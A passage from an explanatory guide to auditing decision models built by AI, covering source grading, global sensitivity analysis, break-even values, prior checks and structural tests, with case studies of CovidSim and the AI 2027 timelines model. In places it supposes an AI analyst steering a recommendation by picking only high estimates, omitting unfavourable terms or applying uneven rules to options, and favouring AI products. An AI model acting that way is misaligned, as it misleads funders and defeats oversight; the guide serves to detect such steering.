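| Proxy: how close is the measure to what we want? | An exact measure | 3 | It covers a similar network, but in another region |
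| Empirical basis | Controlled experiments and large samples | 2 | Researchers can't count averted deaths, so they derived them from expected deaths |
| Method | Best practice in a well-established field | 2 | There was no comparison region without a network |
| Validation | Comparison with independent measurements over a long period | 0 | There is no second study |

Adding the scores and dividing by the maximum of 16 gives a strength of 0.44. This is not the probability that the number is right, nor is it meant to be multiplied by the number. Another scorer might give the empirical basis a 3 because the researchers counted actual deaths in the field, which would raise the strength to 0.50. PBL advises asking several experts and suggests showing their lowest and highest scores in a diagram, because an average can hide their disagreement.

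PBL combines strength with a measure of how much each number contributes to the uncertainty of the result. The numbers to worry about are both weak and influential. A weak number can stay weak if it hardly affects the result, and an influential one is not a concern if it is strong. The auditor won't know which numbers are influential until she varies them, but the 400 is an obvious candidate.

An AI could steer the model by selecting only high estimates from excellent studies. Those sources would still get excellent grades, so grading can't replace the independent search.

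### Priors and expert judgements

Some numbers come from someone's judgement rather than a measurement. They need a source too, because the width of a prior alone can decide which option wins. The auditor asks who made the judgement, how they were asked for it, and whether they had already seen the results.

If a number rests on opinion, the auditor should record how many people gave one, what they know about the subject and whether they have a stake in the decision. If the write-up cites "expert judgement" but the record contains no expert, the number is the AI's own guess and the auditor should label it as one. PBL's scale for empirical basis gives an educated guess a 1 and crude speculation a 0.

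When a number comes from someone's judgement, the auditor needs the exact question they were asked. "How many deaths will the network avert?" and "Could the network avert 400 deaths a year?" may well get different answers, because the second supplies a number to start from. She also needs to know whether several experts answered separately or after hearing one another, and whether they gave a range or a single figure. If an AI supplied the judgement, she can ask it the same question in ten fresh sessions to see how much the answers vary, but ten similar answers from one system still count as only one opinion.

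An auditor can easily check when a number was chosen if the record has dates. GiveWell's researchers settled on their 1% prior for deworming before they looked at the trial, so the trial's result couldn't have influenced it. ChatGPT, however, proposed its three "back-fit" values for the antidepressant model to reach a known result. A prior written after seeing the model's output may still be reasonable, but the auditor should test the model with an earlier one, such as the expectation that the funder wrote down before she opened the model.

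### Sound numbers in a wrong equation

Tracing can show that a model's numbers are sound, but it doesn't test the equations that use them. If USTR had used a pass-through of 0.945, φ would have had a sound source and measured the right quantity. The formula would still have assumed that a tariff on one country doesn't affect imports from any other, and that exports stay the same. Neiman rejects both assumptions for tariffs on so many countries at once. He also rejects the aim of balancing trade with each country separately, an objection that changing φ wouldn't address.

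The network model has the same problem. Even if both the 400 and the ten years had sound sources, the auditor could not tell from them whether the effect fades.

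## Finding out what moves the answer with sensitivity analysis

Once the auditor knows where each number came from, she can change the numbers to see which ones determine the recommendation. She needs both uncertainty analysis, which measures how far the result could be off, and sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs responsible. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) reports that modellers often confuse the two.

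She starts with the ranges the AI delivered. She already knows the range for the network's yearly effect is too narrow, but she wants to see how much difference each correction makes.

### One input at a time

One-at-a-time analysis moves one input to each end of its range and leaves the others at their central values. The network model needs six runs:

| Input moved | Deaths averted by the network | Deaths averted by the stockpile |
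|---|---|---|
| Yearly effect: 300 | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| Yearly effect: 500 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Duration: 8 years | 3,200 | 2,500 |
| Duration: 12 years | 4,800 | 2,500 |
| Stockpile: low end | 4,000 | 1,875 |
| Stockpile: high end | 4,000 | 3,125 |

The network wins every time, so the AI could truthfully write that no single input changes the recommendation within its range. But the recommendation can change when several inputs are unfavourable at once. If the network averts 300 deaths a year for 8 years, it averts 2,400 in total, fewer than the stockpile's upper value of 3,125.

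Saltelli and Annoni's *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) gives a geometric argument against varying one input at a time. The possible values of three inputs form a cube, with the central values in the middle. One-at-a-time runs reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so they all lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube, but with ten inputs, its ten-dimensional equivalent fills only 0.25% of the space. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025) points out that even these figures overstate the coverage, because the runs lie on a few lines through the middle and miss most of the sphere too. In the network model, every combination that favours the stockpile lies outside the sphere.

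If a model only adds its inputs together, the auditor can work out the effect of any combination of changes from the one-at-a-time results. She can't do this for most strategy models, because they multiply inputs. Changing one input at a time is still very common, though. In the review by Saltelli and colleagues, 42% of highly cited papers failed to explore the range of possible inputs properly. They suggest several reasons, including that a model is more likely to crash when many inputs change at once, and that an honest analysis may produce a range too wide to please whoever commissioned it. An AI system asked for "a sensitivity analysis" may well change only one input at a time, so the auditor should ask for a "global sensitivity analysis".

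### All inputs together

In a global analysis, the computer draws a value for every input at once, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. If the inputs are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, the stockpile is the better choice in about 2.5% of runs. An analyst could then report a 97.5% probability that the network is better.

That figure depends on treating a network's yearly effect and its duration as independent, but good maintenance might increase both. If the two rise and fall exactly together, the stockpile wins in about 7% of runs.

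The result depends even more on the ranges. The study behind the estimate of 400 deaths a year has a standard error of 200, so the auditor replaces the range of 300 to 500 with a bell curve of that width. The stockpile now wins in about 24% of runs. The stockpile's range still comes from the AI's rule of thumb, so this figure may change again when she traces that range to its source.

### Adding the missing term

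The auditor listed the constant effect as an assumption without a source, and she can now test how much it matters. If the network loses a fraction *f* of its effect each year, it averts this many deaths over *n* years:

yearly effect × (1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*) / *f*

She goes back to the AI's original three ranges and repeats the global analysis with different fades:

| Yearly fade | Deaths averted by the network at central values | Chance that the network wins |
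|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,000 | 97.5% |
| 5% | 3,210 | 85% |
| 10% | 2,605 | 56% |
| 15% | 2,142 | 24% |
| 20% | 1,785 | 6% |

At central values, the ranking flips at a fade of about 11% a year. The same three ranges can therefore make either option look almost certain to win, depending on the fade assumed. The 97.5% in the first row means the network is very likely to win if its effect never fades, and the auditor should state that condition wherever the figure appears. Every probability that comes from varying a model's inputs has a similar condition, because the calculation assumes the equation is correct.

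### Dividing the spread among the inputs

When many inputs vary together, the auditor needs to know how much each contributes to the spread of results. The standard measures are Sobol indices, which divide the variance of the output among the inputs. Let *Y* be the output, in this case the network's deaths averted minus the stockpile's, and let *Xᵢ* be one input. The first-order index is:

*Sᵢ* = V[E(*Y* | *Xᵢ*)] / V(*Y*)

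Here E means an average and V a variance. An auditor calculates the numerator by fixing the input at one value, averaging the output over all the other inputs, repeating this for each of the input's other values, and taking the variance of those averages. The index is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if the auditor learned the input's true value.

In the AI's version, when the yearly effect is fixed at *y*, the average output is 10*y* − 2,500. The yearly effect is drawn evenly between 300 and 500, so its variance is 200²/12, or about 3,333. Multiplying by 10² gives the variance of that average, 333,333. The variance of the whole output is about 681,300, so the yearly effect accounts for 49% of it.

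An input can also matter through its combinations with others. The total index includes these interactions:

*Tᵢ* = E[V(*Y* | *X₋ᵢ*)] / V(*Y*)

*X₋ᵢ* stands for every input except *Xᵢ*. The numerator is the variance that would remain, on average, if someone knew all the other inputs. For the yearly effect, the total index is 49.6% and the first-order index is 48.9%. The total index is slightly higher because an extra year of operation is worth more when the network averts more deaths a year. If an input has a total index near zero, the auditor can fix it at its central value without losing much.

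For longer models, a computer estimates the indices from random samples. It draws two tables of input values, each with *N* rows and one column per input, and runs the model on every row of the first table. Then it takes one input, replaces that column with the matching column from the second table, and runs the rows again. A formula known as Jansen's estimator compares the two sets of results:

*Tᵢ* ≈ Σ (old result − new result)² / (2*N* × V(*Y*))

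If replacing the column never changes a result, the index is zero. The computer repeats this for each of the *k* inputs. Calculating the first-order indices also requires running the model on the second table, which brings the total to *N*(*k* + 2) runs. With 1,000 rows, that means 5,000 runs for three inputs and 102,000 for a hundred. This short model finishes 5,000 runs in less than a second, but a simulation that takes an hour per run would need about seven months.

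Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, tested eight estimators of the total index under widely varying conditions. Jansen's was among the most accurate at both ranking inputs and estimating the indices. In theory, an input's total index can't be smaller than its first-order index, but *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) notes that common estimators can break this rule. An auditor who sees this should first ask for more runs.

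For slow models with many inputs, Morris designs are a useful first step because they need fewer runs. The computer picks a random starting point, moves the inputs one at a time by a small step, and divides each change in output by the size of the step. It then repeats this from other starting points, so the inputs don't always start at their central values. Ten starting points and a hundred inputs take 1,010 runs. The results are good enough to screen out unimportant inputs, although *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs* (2026) shows that the original design can cover the possible values poorly and repeat some points.

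The next table gives the first-order indices for four versions of the network model. In versions that include the fade, it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 20% a year.

| | AI's version | Wider yearly effect | Fade added | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly effect | 49% | 91% | 20% | 72% |
| Duration | 31% | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Stockpile | 19% | 3% | 17% | 5% |
| Fade | not in model | not in model | 54% | 16% |
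| Interactions | 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Chance that the stockpile wins | 2.5% | 24% | 46% | 49% |

A sensitivity index can only rank the inputs a model includes, so the fade has no share of the variance in the AI's version, which leaves it out.

The last column shows another limit. The fade accounts for only 16% of the variance, but adding it to the version with the wider yearly effect raises the stockpile's chance from 24% to 49%. A fade can only reduce the network's total, so it mainly shifts the results in one direction, whereas the yearly effect could be higher or lower than 400 and mainly widens the spread. Researching the yearly effect next would reduce the uncertainty most, but the fade deserves more attention when looking for steering.

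### CovidSim

A sensitivity analysis of CovidSim, a human-built epidemic simulation from Imperial College London, shows what a full analysis of this kind can and can't reveal. CovidSim helped persuade the British government in March 2020 to switch to suppressing the coronavirus. In a study published in 2021, researchers from Amsterdam, London and Poznań tested how much its predictions depended on its inputs.

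The model has 940 parameters, far too many to vary together. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers picked 60 to explore and narrowed these to 19 for the main analysis. They gave each of the 19 a range based on data or expert opinion, treated every value in that range as equally likely, and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. Their software concentrated on the inputs that seemed to matter, so they needed far fewer runs than the standard sampling method would have required.

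Three inputs accounted for about half of the variance in deaths in one scenario and two thirds in the other. They were the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the effect of social distancing, and the delay before sick people isolate. Interactions between inputs accounted for no more than 10% to 20%.

The model amplified the uncertainty in its inputs. Relative to their averages, the inputs had a typical spread of about 20%, while the predicted deaths had a spread of 61% in one scenario and 39% in the other. Imperial's original report predicted 8,700 deaths over 800 days in the scenario with stricter controls. The average across the new runs was roughly twice that, and a few runs gave five or six times as many.

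Even these wide distributions did not capture the actual death count. In the stricter scenario, the model clearly predicted too few deaths. It did better in the other scenario, but the simulated epidemic still started too slowly. The researchers concluded that varying the parameters was not enough, and that the model's structure and the choice of scenario needed the same scrutiny. The Imperial team, however, had not claimed that their settings would match the later death count. Their main message was that Britain would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous, and an error in the number of deaths doesn't refute that.

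Some newer tools report the effects of parameters and assumptions separately. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026) does this for a COVID-19 model, using language models to reason about simulations. Replacing permanent immunity with immunity that wanes over 180 days, an assumption much like a fade, raised the peak by 22.3% and added 15,240 deaths. Assuming mostly severe cases instead of mostly mild ones raised the peak by only 8.1% but added 31,100 deaths. Which assumption matters most depends on the output, so the auditor should test the output that appears on the funder's page.

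### Break-even values and losing combinations

A break-even value is the value of an input at which the recommended option changes. It doesn't depend on a range or probability distribution that someone chose, so it is harder to manipulate than the 97.5%.

| Input | Value in the model | Break-even value | AI's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's yearly effect | 400 deaths | 250 deaths | 300 to 500 |
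| Network's duration | 10 years | 6.25 years | 8 to 12 |
| Stockpile's effect | 2,500 deaths | 4,000 deaths | 1,875 to 3,125 |
| Yearly fade | 0% | about 11% | none |
| Yearly running costs | $0 | $600,000 | none |

For every input with a range, the break-even value lies outside that range, so the one-at-a-time analysis found nothing. The fade and the running costs have no range, and the auditor had to add them to the model herself to find their break-even values.

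She can then check the 11% with someone who has run such networks, but before mentioning that figure, she should ask how much of their effect the networks usually lose.

Break-even values for single inputs, like one-at-a-time analysis, miss the effect of changing several inputs together. If the network averts 350 deaths a year and lasts nine years, a fade of 6% is enough to put the stockpile ahead, although none of these three changes would reverse the ranking alone.

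Scenario discovery is a way to search for such combinations. The computer runs the model thousands of times, marks every run in which the recommendation changes, and looks for a simple description that fits most of the marked runs and few of the others. Analysts judge a description by its coverage (the share of marked runs it includes) and its density (the share of its runs that are marked).

With the AI's three ranges and a fade between 0% and 20%, the stockpile wins in 46% of runs. The description "the fade is above 10%" covers 81% of those runs and has a density of 74%. Adding "and the yearly effect is below 400" raises the density to 91% but cuts the coverage to about half. The shorter description is more useful to the funder because it shows that most of the risk in choosing the network comes from one factor, the fade, which she can ask about.

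The percentages depend on how the auditor sampled the runs, as the 97.5% did. The description depends less on the sampling, because a fade above 10% is bad for the network however likely anyone thinks it is.

### Testing a prior

A prior needs its own tests, because its effect depends on how it combines with the evidence. In a prior predictive check, the auditor runs the model on the prior alone and judges whether the results are believable.

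The two analysts both expected a typical network to avert about 100 deaths a year, but the first used a standard deviation of 100 and the second used 400. The first analyst's prior gives a 16% chance that the network causes more deaths than it prevents, and the second's gives 40%. A 40% chance seems far too high for a warning system, and the second analyst may not have noticed that her prior implied it.

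The check can also show whether a prior makes the actual evidence surprising. With the study's standard error of 200 included, the first analyst's prior implies about a 9% chance of a result of 400 or more, and the second's implies about 25%. Neither probability is low enough to rule out a prior, so the check won't settle the analysts' disagreement.

If the AI treats its range of 300 to 500 as a prior, with every value equally likely, the prior alone is enough to make the network the recommended option before any evidence goes in. Even at the lowest value in the range, the network averts 3,000 deaths over ten years, compared with 2,500 for the stockpile.

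Another test, power-scaling, makes the prior stronger or weaker and looks at how far the answer moves. It raises the prior's probability density to a power α and rescales the result so that the probabilities still add up to 1. An α of 2 strengthens the prior, and an α of 0.5 weakens it. For a bell curve, this simply divides the variance by α. The table shows the deaths averted over ten years after each analyst combines her prior with the study:

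| | Weaker prior (α = 0.5) | Original prior (α = 1) | Stronger prior (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 100 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,333 |
| Standard deviation 400 | 3,667 | 3,400 | 3,000 |

The first analyst prefers the stockpile in all three columns, and the second prefers the network. Each could report that her recommendation is robust to her prior, even though they disagree. Power-scaling only tests priors close to the original, so it doesn't replace asking a second person for theirs. The auditor can also look for the break-even power, the α at which the two options tie. The first analyst would have to weaken her prior to an α of 0.25 to reach it, and the second would have to strengthen hers to 4.

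Power-scaling can't detect the influence of a flat prior, because a flat prior keeps the same shape when raised to any power. The AI's range of 300 to 500 would therefore show no sensitivity, even though it is the hardest of the three priors for data to override. The auditor has to widen the range to see its effect.

### When an input changes nothing

If changing an input that ought to matter barely moves the result, there may be a problem with the model's structure. Auditors tend to treat a stable result as good news, but it is only sometimes. Before running the analysis, the auditor should write down which inputs she expects to matter and in which direction, since almost any pattern looks reasonable afterwards.

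If an important input has no effect, the cause may be one of these:

- **The range is too narrow.** She widens it well beyond what seems plausible and tries again.
- **No formula uses the input.** This was the case for the patients who stopped taking semaglutide in the AI-built liver model.
- **Another term cancels it.** A discount that someone readjusts to keep the total plausible will absorb almost any change, as could have happened with GiveWell's deworming estimate.
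- **The equation leaves it little room to matter.** The timeline model behind AI 2027, a forecast of AI progress, is nearly indifferent to its starting value.

Insensitivity can also be correct. If the effect fades by 20% a year, extending the network's life from 10 years to 20 adds only about 190 deaths averted, because little of the effect is left by then. In the AI's version, where the effect stays constant, the same extension adds 4,000. An engineer might well find it odd that a network's twentieth year is worth as much as its first, so an auditor can use this test to notice the constant effect even if she has never thought about fading.

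Saltelli and colleagues point out that a strong response to a supposedly irrelevant input may reveal a coding error or a conceptual mistake in the model. They add that a global analysis usually turns up errors, because it tests combinations of inputs that the model's builder never tried.

### Sensitivity auditing

Someone has to decide what to vary in all these methods. Sensitivity auditing extends them to the decisions around a model, such as who framed the question and what the modeller took for granted. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) sets out seven rules for sensitivity auditing, and the European Commission's guidelines on impact assessment now recommend it. The wording below follows the later version in *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022).

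| Rule | Applied to the network model |
|---|---|
| Check for rhetorical use of mathematics | Does "97.5%" make one line of multiplication seem more authoritative than it is? |
| Hunt for assumptions | The effect never fades, and the network gets credit for every fall in deaths |
| Detect "garbage in, garbage out", meaning uncertainty that someone has shrunk or inflated | The range is 300 to 500, although the study's standard error is 200 |
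| Anticipate criticism | Publish the 11% break-even before a critic finds it |
| Aim for transparency | Release the code, the prompts and the log |
| Do the right sums, not just the sums right | Should running costs count, and who loses if the funder rejects the stockpile? |
| Perform thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analyses | Vary everything together, including the terms the AI left out |

A Dutch case shows why it is useful to search for a model's assumptions. The Netherlands' public health institute, RIVM, estimated that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year, out of about 110. Researchers later found 35 assumptions behind the estimate, not all of them stated in the report, and held a workshop where experts, including some from RIVM, ranked them by influence. The top-ranked assumption was that living near power lines causes leukaemia at all.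 The most influential assumptions also tended to have the weakest support.

The ministry had told RIVM to assume this, so the institute had done its job. But a newspaper reader would probably take the figure as evidence that power lines cause leukaemia. Varying the parameters in RIVM's calculation would not have exposed the problem. According to Saltelli and colleagues, the most doubtful assumptions came earlier and were hidden in risk figures from epidemiology.

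Auditors have also found an assumption similar to the constant effect in a study of how the world could feed itself in 2050. Saltelli and three colleagues write in a 2023 chapter that the study assumed a constant rise in crop yields for decades, despite soil erosion and exhaustion. Lo Piano and colleagues discuss the study's projection that farmland could shrink by 438 million hectares, which had three significant digits and no range, even though figures for the current area are uncertain by about 20%.

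Lo Piano and colleagues accept that a checklist's results depend on who applies it, because choosing the inputs, ranges and distributions takes judgement. They also accept that both sides in a dispute can use the rules, one to defend a model and the other to attack it. Lo Piano and colleagues see this use by both sides as an advantage, because each side then has to engage with the other's evidence.

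That is only partly reassuring, because an auditor can steer too. If she keeps the AI's other ranges, the stockpile wins in about 7% of runs when she lets the fade vary between 0% and 5% a year, and in 46% when she lets it vary between 0% and 20%. She could defend either range, and she could try both before choosing one to report. She should therefore take the same precautions that apply to the AI by writing down her ranges and reasons before she runs anything, keeping a log, and reporting the break-even value along with any probability. Saltelli and colleagues would also involve people from outside the modelling team, including those the decision affects.

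The economist Edward Leamer proposed that a conclusion is sturdy only if the set of assumptions behind it is wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of answers is narrow enough to be useful. The network model currently fails this test. With the study's full uncertainty and a fade of up to 20%, each option wins about half the time. Better evidence on how fast such networks fade would help the funder more than running the model again.

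## Testing the structure with extreme, past and swapped inputs

The auditor could vary the fade because she had read the code herself and noticed that the effect never changed. In a longer model she might miss an assumption like that. She can also find a faulty equation by giving the model inputs for which she already knows roughly what should happen. She doesn't need a second model for this, or often any new data.

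These tests resemble the verification checks, except that the auditor compares the results with what would happen in the world rather than with the model's own description. She writes down what she expects before she runs any tests.

### Extreme inputs

Three extreme inputs for the network model show the method. The second assumes that the disease kills 3,000 people a year in the region.

| Input | What she expects | What the model gives | What the equation lacks |
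|---|---|---|---|
| The network runs for 100 years | A total that levels off | 40,000 deaths averted | Wear |
| The network averts 5,000 deaths a year | At most 3,000 a year | 50,000 deaths averted in ten years | A ceiling |
| The grant is $1,000 | Almost no deaths averted | 4,000 deaths averted, at 25 cents each | A link between money and effect |

In the first test, the benefit is exactly proportional to the network's life, so a century-old sensor is worth as much as a new one.

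Extreme values magnify faults that are hard to see at ordinary ones. A fade of 1% a year lowers the ten-year total only from 4,000 to about 3,825, but the 100-year total from 40,000 to about 25,400.

An extreme input can show that a term is missing, but not that the term matters for this decision. Nobody is proposing a 100-year network, and almost every equation breaks down somewhere. One that fails at 100 years may work well enough at ten. To check whether a missing term matters, the auditor goes back to the break-even values. Wear matters, because a fade of about 11% a year reverses the recommendation. The missing ceiling doesn't, because even the top of the AI's range, 500 deaths a year, is far below 3,000. The missing link between money and effect would matter only if the funder considered splitting the grant, since the model would then count the effect of a whole network for half the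 money.

### Past data

A backcast runs a forecasting model from a past date to see whether it reproduces what happened next. The funder's network doesn't exist yet, but the other region's does. The study of that network covers only its first two years, when the network averted 800 deaths.

If the errors in those two years are independent, the data can't distinguish a constant effect from a 20% fade. The network would have averted 400 deaths in each year with a constant effect, or about 444 and then 356 with the fade. That is a difference of about 88 deaths between the years, and the standard error on the difference is about 400.

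Six more years of records would help distinguish a constant effect from a fading one. A constant effect would mean an average of 400 deaths averted a year over that period, compared with about 175 for a fading one. The gap of 225 is roughly twice the standard error of a six-year average, so the test would be useful but not conclusive. This calculation is worth doing before the backcast, because a test that both versions would pass can't support one over the other.

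AI-built models have an extra problem here, because the AI may have learned from its training data what happened after the chosen date. Its success then shows memory more than skill. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) note in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that language models are hard to test on past questions without clear information about their training data. Records that are unpublished or newer than the AI make a better test.

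### The AI 2027 timelines model

The best-documented case of these two tests concerns a model built by people rather than AI, and nobody alleges that they meant to mislead. AI 2027 is a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published it in April 2025, and almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

The scenario is based on a simulation of when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the simulation's two methods extends METR's time horizon, using the stricter version that requires an AI to succeed 80% of the time. The horizon starts at 15 minutes. One forecaster put the threshold for a superhuman coder at 1.5 months of work, and another, Eli Lifland, at ten years.

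The group gave about 45% probability to a horizon that grows faster than exponentially. At the central estimate, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The write-up gave no equation for this curve, so a physicist who blogs as titotal worked one out in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*.

Let *T₀* be the length of the first doubling and α the reduction, here 0.1. The time needed for *n* doublings is a geometric series:

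*t* = *T₀* + *T₀*(1 − α) + *T₀*(1 − α)² + … + *T₀*(1 − α)^(*n*−1) = *T₀* × (1 − (1 − α)^*n*) / α

The reduction limits the total time the doublings can take, just as the fade limits the total deaths a fading network can avert, because both totals are the same kind of sum. As *n* grows, (1 − α)^*n* shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into *T₀*/α. With the central values, that is 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. Counting from April 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite in January 2029. After that, the equation gives meaningless results. When titotal entered the year 2030, the answer was a complex number.

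The starting horizon doesn't appear in *T₀*/α at all, so the curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever AI systems can do today. The next table shows how long the horizon takes to reach 1.5 months of work (about 250 hours) from two starting values:

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 45 months | 29 months |
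| 15 nanoseconds | 206 months | Just under 45 months |

Lowering the starting value by a factor of 60 billion, to 15 nanoseconds (about the time light takes to cross a room), delays the faster-than-exponential curve by only about 15 months.

A Reddit user, mambo-12345, tried this on the group's own simulation, which mixes several curves and draws many of its inputs at random. With a starting value of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, according to titotal, and the median was 2035.

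The date of infinity depends only on *T₀* and α. The simulation drew *T₀* from a range but set α to 10% in every run. An α of 5% would have moved the date from 45 months to 90, and an α of 15% would have moved it to 30. Since α never varied, Sobol indices would have attributed none of the spread to it. titotal found no explanation for the choice of 10%. Lifland added uncertainty in α to the next version.

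The simulation also assumes that AI tools speed up AI research, which shortens the forecasts further. It sets today's research speed at 1.1 times the speed without AI tools. In Lifland's version, this rises by equal ratios to 8.5 times when a superhuman coder arrives. titotal did a backcast, running the same formula backwards, and got a speed of about 0.6 times for 2022, as if AI tools had slowed researchers down. The formula also implied that AI progress had become 66% faster since 2022, though one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools added only 3% to 30%.

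The group blamed this largely on a bug. Lifland meant to apply the equal ratios to the gain above 1, which goes from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway through, the intended speed is 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.87, but the code used √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06. The mistake was hard to see in the forecast, where a speed of 3 looks as plausible as 1.9, but in the backcast it produced a speed below 1, which is impossible if AI tools only help.

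Fixing this bug pushed the median date back by nine months. It was the main correction that the group credits directly to titotal. The group also made changes in response to another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few changes of its own. Together, the changes moved the median for Lifland's version of the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid each critic $500.

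With the bug fixed, the faster-than-exponential curve matched past time horizons much better, and the exponential curve matched the earliest ones worse. The group admitted that the good match was partly luck, because nobody had run a backcast before publication. It also argued that the oldest data points deserve less weight, since they come from a different set of tasks. This argument has some merit. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 AI models and left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed big changes to the test software.

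The group replies that the 15-nanosecond test changes one input and wrongly leaves another alone. In its view, doublings get easier because AI systems become more capable, not because time passes. Someone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore lengthen the first doubling too, which shifts the whole curve to the right. On that reading, a system with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes, and the absurd result disappears.

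The reply explains well what the curve is supposed to mean, but the code didn't connect the two inputs. A user who entered a lower measured horizon would have got nearly the same date, with no warning that the doubling time also needed to change. The reply also makes α more important, because it now determines how doubling times change at every level of ability.

The group gives two reasons for expecting growth to be faster than exponential. First, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. For the horizon to become infinite with a finite amount of computing power and research progress, it must at some point grow faster than any exponential. Second, long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so moving from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should require fewer new skills than moving from one-minute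 tasks to two-minute tasks. The group concedes that its thinking on this was underdeveloped in April 2025, but it would now give such growth a probability of more than 45%.

titotal doubts that long tasks get easier in this way, partly because AI systems learn from examples and there are fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones. Even if the group is right about the general shape, its reasons don't lead to 10%. Lifland later estimated how hard successive doublings should be without first checking what his estimates implied for the curve. They suggested that the curve speeds up too early, while tasks are still short. The group kept the equation because it found no better one that was as simple, and lowered the central reduction to 8%.

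METR's January 2026 data show time horizons doubling about every 89 days since 2024, faster than the 4.5 months (137 days) that the simulation started from. The comparison is rough because METR's data are for horizons at a 50% success rate, but the forecast has done well on speed so far.

The dispute about shape is harder to settle. If two curves start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and it stays constant in the first but shrinks by 10% with each doubling in the second, they are only 21% apart after a year. After two years, the second curve is 3.7 times higher. The uncertainty in the measurements is much larger than the 21% gap. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies figures from METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4. A single jump to a shorter but constant doubling time would also look much like the start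 of a shrinking one.

Newer AI systems should make the difference easier to see, but METR is running out of tasks that are long enough. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the larger task set as nearly saturated. The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol can't settle the question either, because they depend heavily on how METR counts cheating.

### Swapped options

The auditor can also test whether a model treats its options alike, most simply by swapping the names "network" and "stockpile" in the code and leaving everything else unchanged. The results should be the same except for the swapped names. If the numbers change, some part of the code, such as a default lifetime for anything called a network, depends on the name.

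Swapping the rules is more revealing. The model credits the network with ten years of benefit and the stockpile with one, so the auditor tries each rule on both:

| Rule | Network | Stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| As delivered | 4,000 deaths averted | 2,500 deaths averted |
| Both earn ten years at full effect | 4,000 | 25,000 |
| Both earn one year | 400 | 2,500 |

The network wins only when the two options follow different rules. The options do differ, since medicine is gone once doctors have given it out, while a network can send another warning the next year, so the different rules don't prove that the model is biased. The figure of 25,000 is still not credible.

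But the auditor now has a stated reason, that the stockpile gets used up, and she can ask whether the network runs down too. It does, because equipment wears out and trained staff leave. The AI counted this decline for the stockpile and ignored it for the network. She can check every other rule in the model the same way. If the AI counted storage costs for the stockpile, it should count running costs for the network, and if it discounted one study for being small, it should discount any other study that is just as small.

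A swap is a fair test only if the thing swapped shouldn't matter. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program stronger than any human. Rotating the board leaves a player's chances unchanged only if there are no pawns, which move in one direction, and no castling, so they generated 200,000 positions that met both conditions. In 20.2% of them, rotating or mirroring the board changed the program's evaluation by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Changes above 0.5 occurred in only 0.09%. A beginner can easily recognise such errors, even though no human could say what the right evaluation was.

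The auditor can also swap the order of the options in the request to the AI system. She sends the original request to twenty fresh sessions with the network listed first, and to twenty more with the stockpile listed first. Any one pair of models may differ by chance, so she compares how often each option wins in the two groups.

### The same evidence for both options

If the evidence for both options is the same, any remaining preference must come from the model. The auditor first enters 250 deaths averted a year for the network, or 2,500 over ten years. Both options now cost $4,000 per death averted, and the model correctly ranks them equal.

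Then, for each option, she enters a study that found no effect. If the AI used single figures, both totals fall to zero. But if it treated its ranges as priors, the network's total can't fall below 3,000 deaths averted, or the stockpile's below 1,875. The model would then recommend the network even if studies showed that neither option works.

A third version gives both options a study with the same result and the same standard error. A model that keeps most of one estimate and heavily discounts the other is using different priors for the two options. There may be a good reason, such as a long record of similar projects for one option, but the AI should be able to cite it.

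This test also works on the AI itself. The auditor describes two programmes with identical costs, effects and evidence, and asks the AI to recommend one in each of 20 fresh sessions. If it chose the same programme in 18 of them, the result would be very unlikely to be due to chance. To check whether the AI favours AI products, she could call one programme an AI-based warning system and the other a warning system run by nurses, then swap the labels. She should keep the descriptions short, because an AI that knows real facts about either kind of system could have a legitimate reason to prefer it.

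### Consistency checks

All these tests share a general form, which Fluri and colleagues set out. Each test uses related inputs whose correct answers must also be related in a known way. When a model's answers break that relationship, at least one of them is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing and use it when nobody knows a program's correct output.

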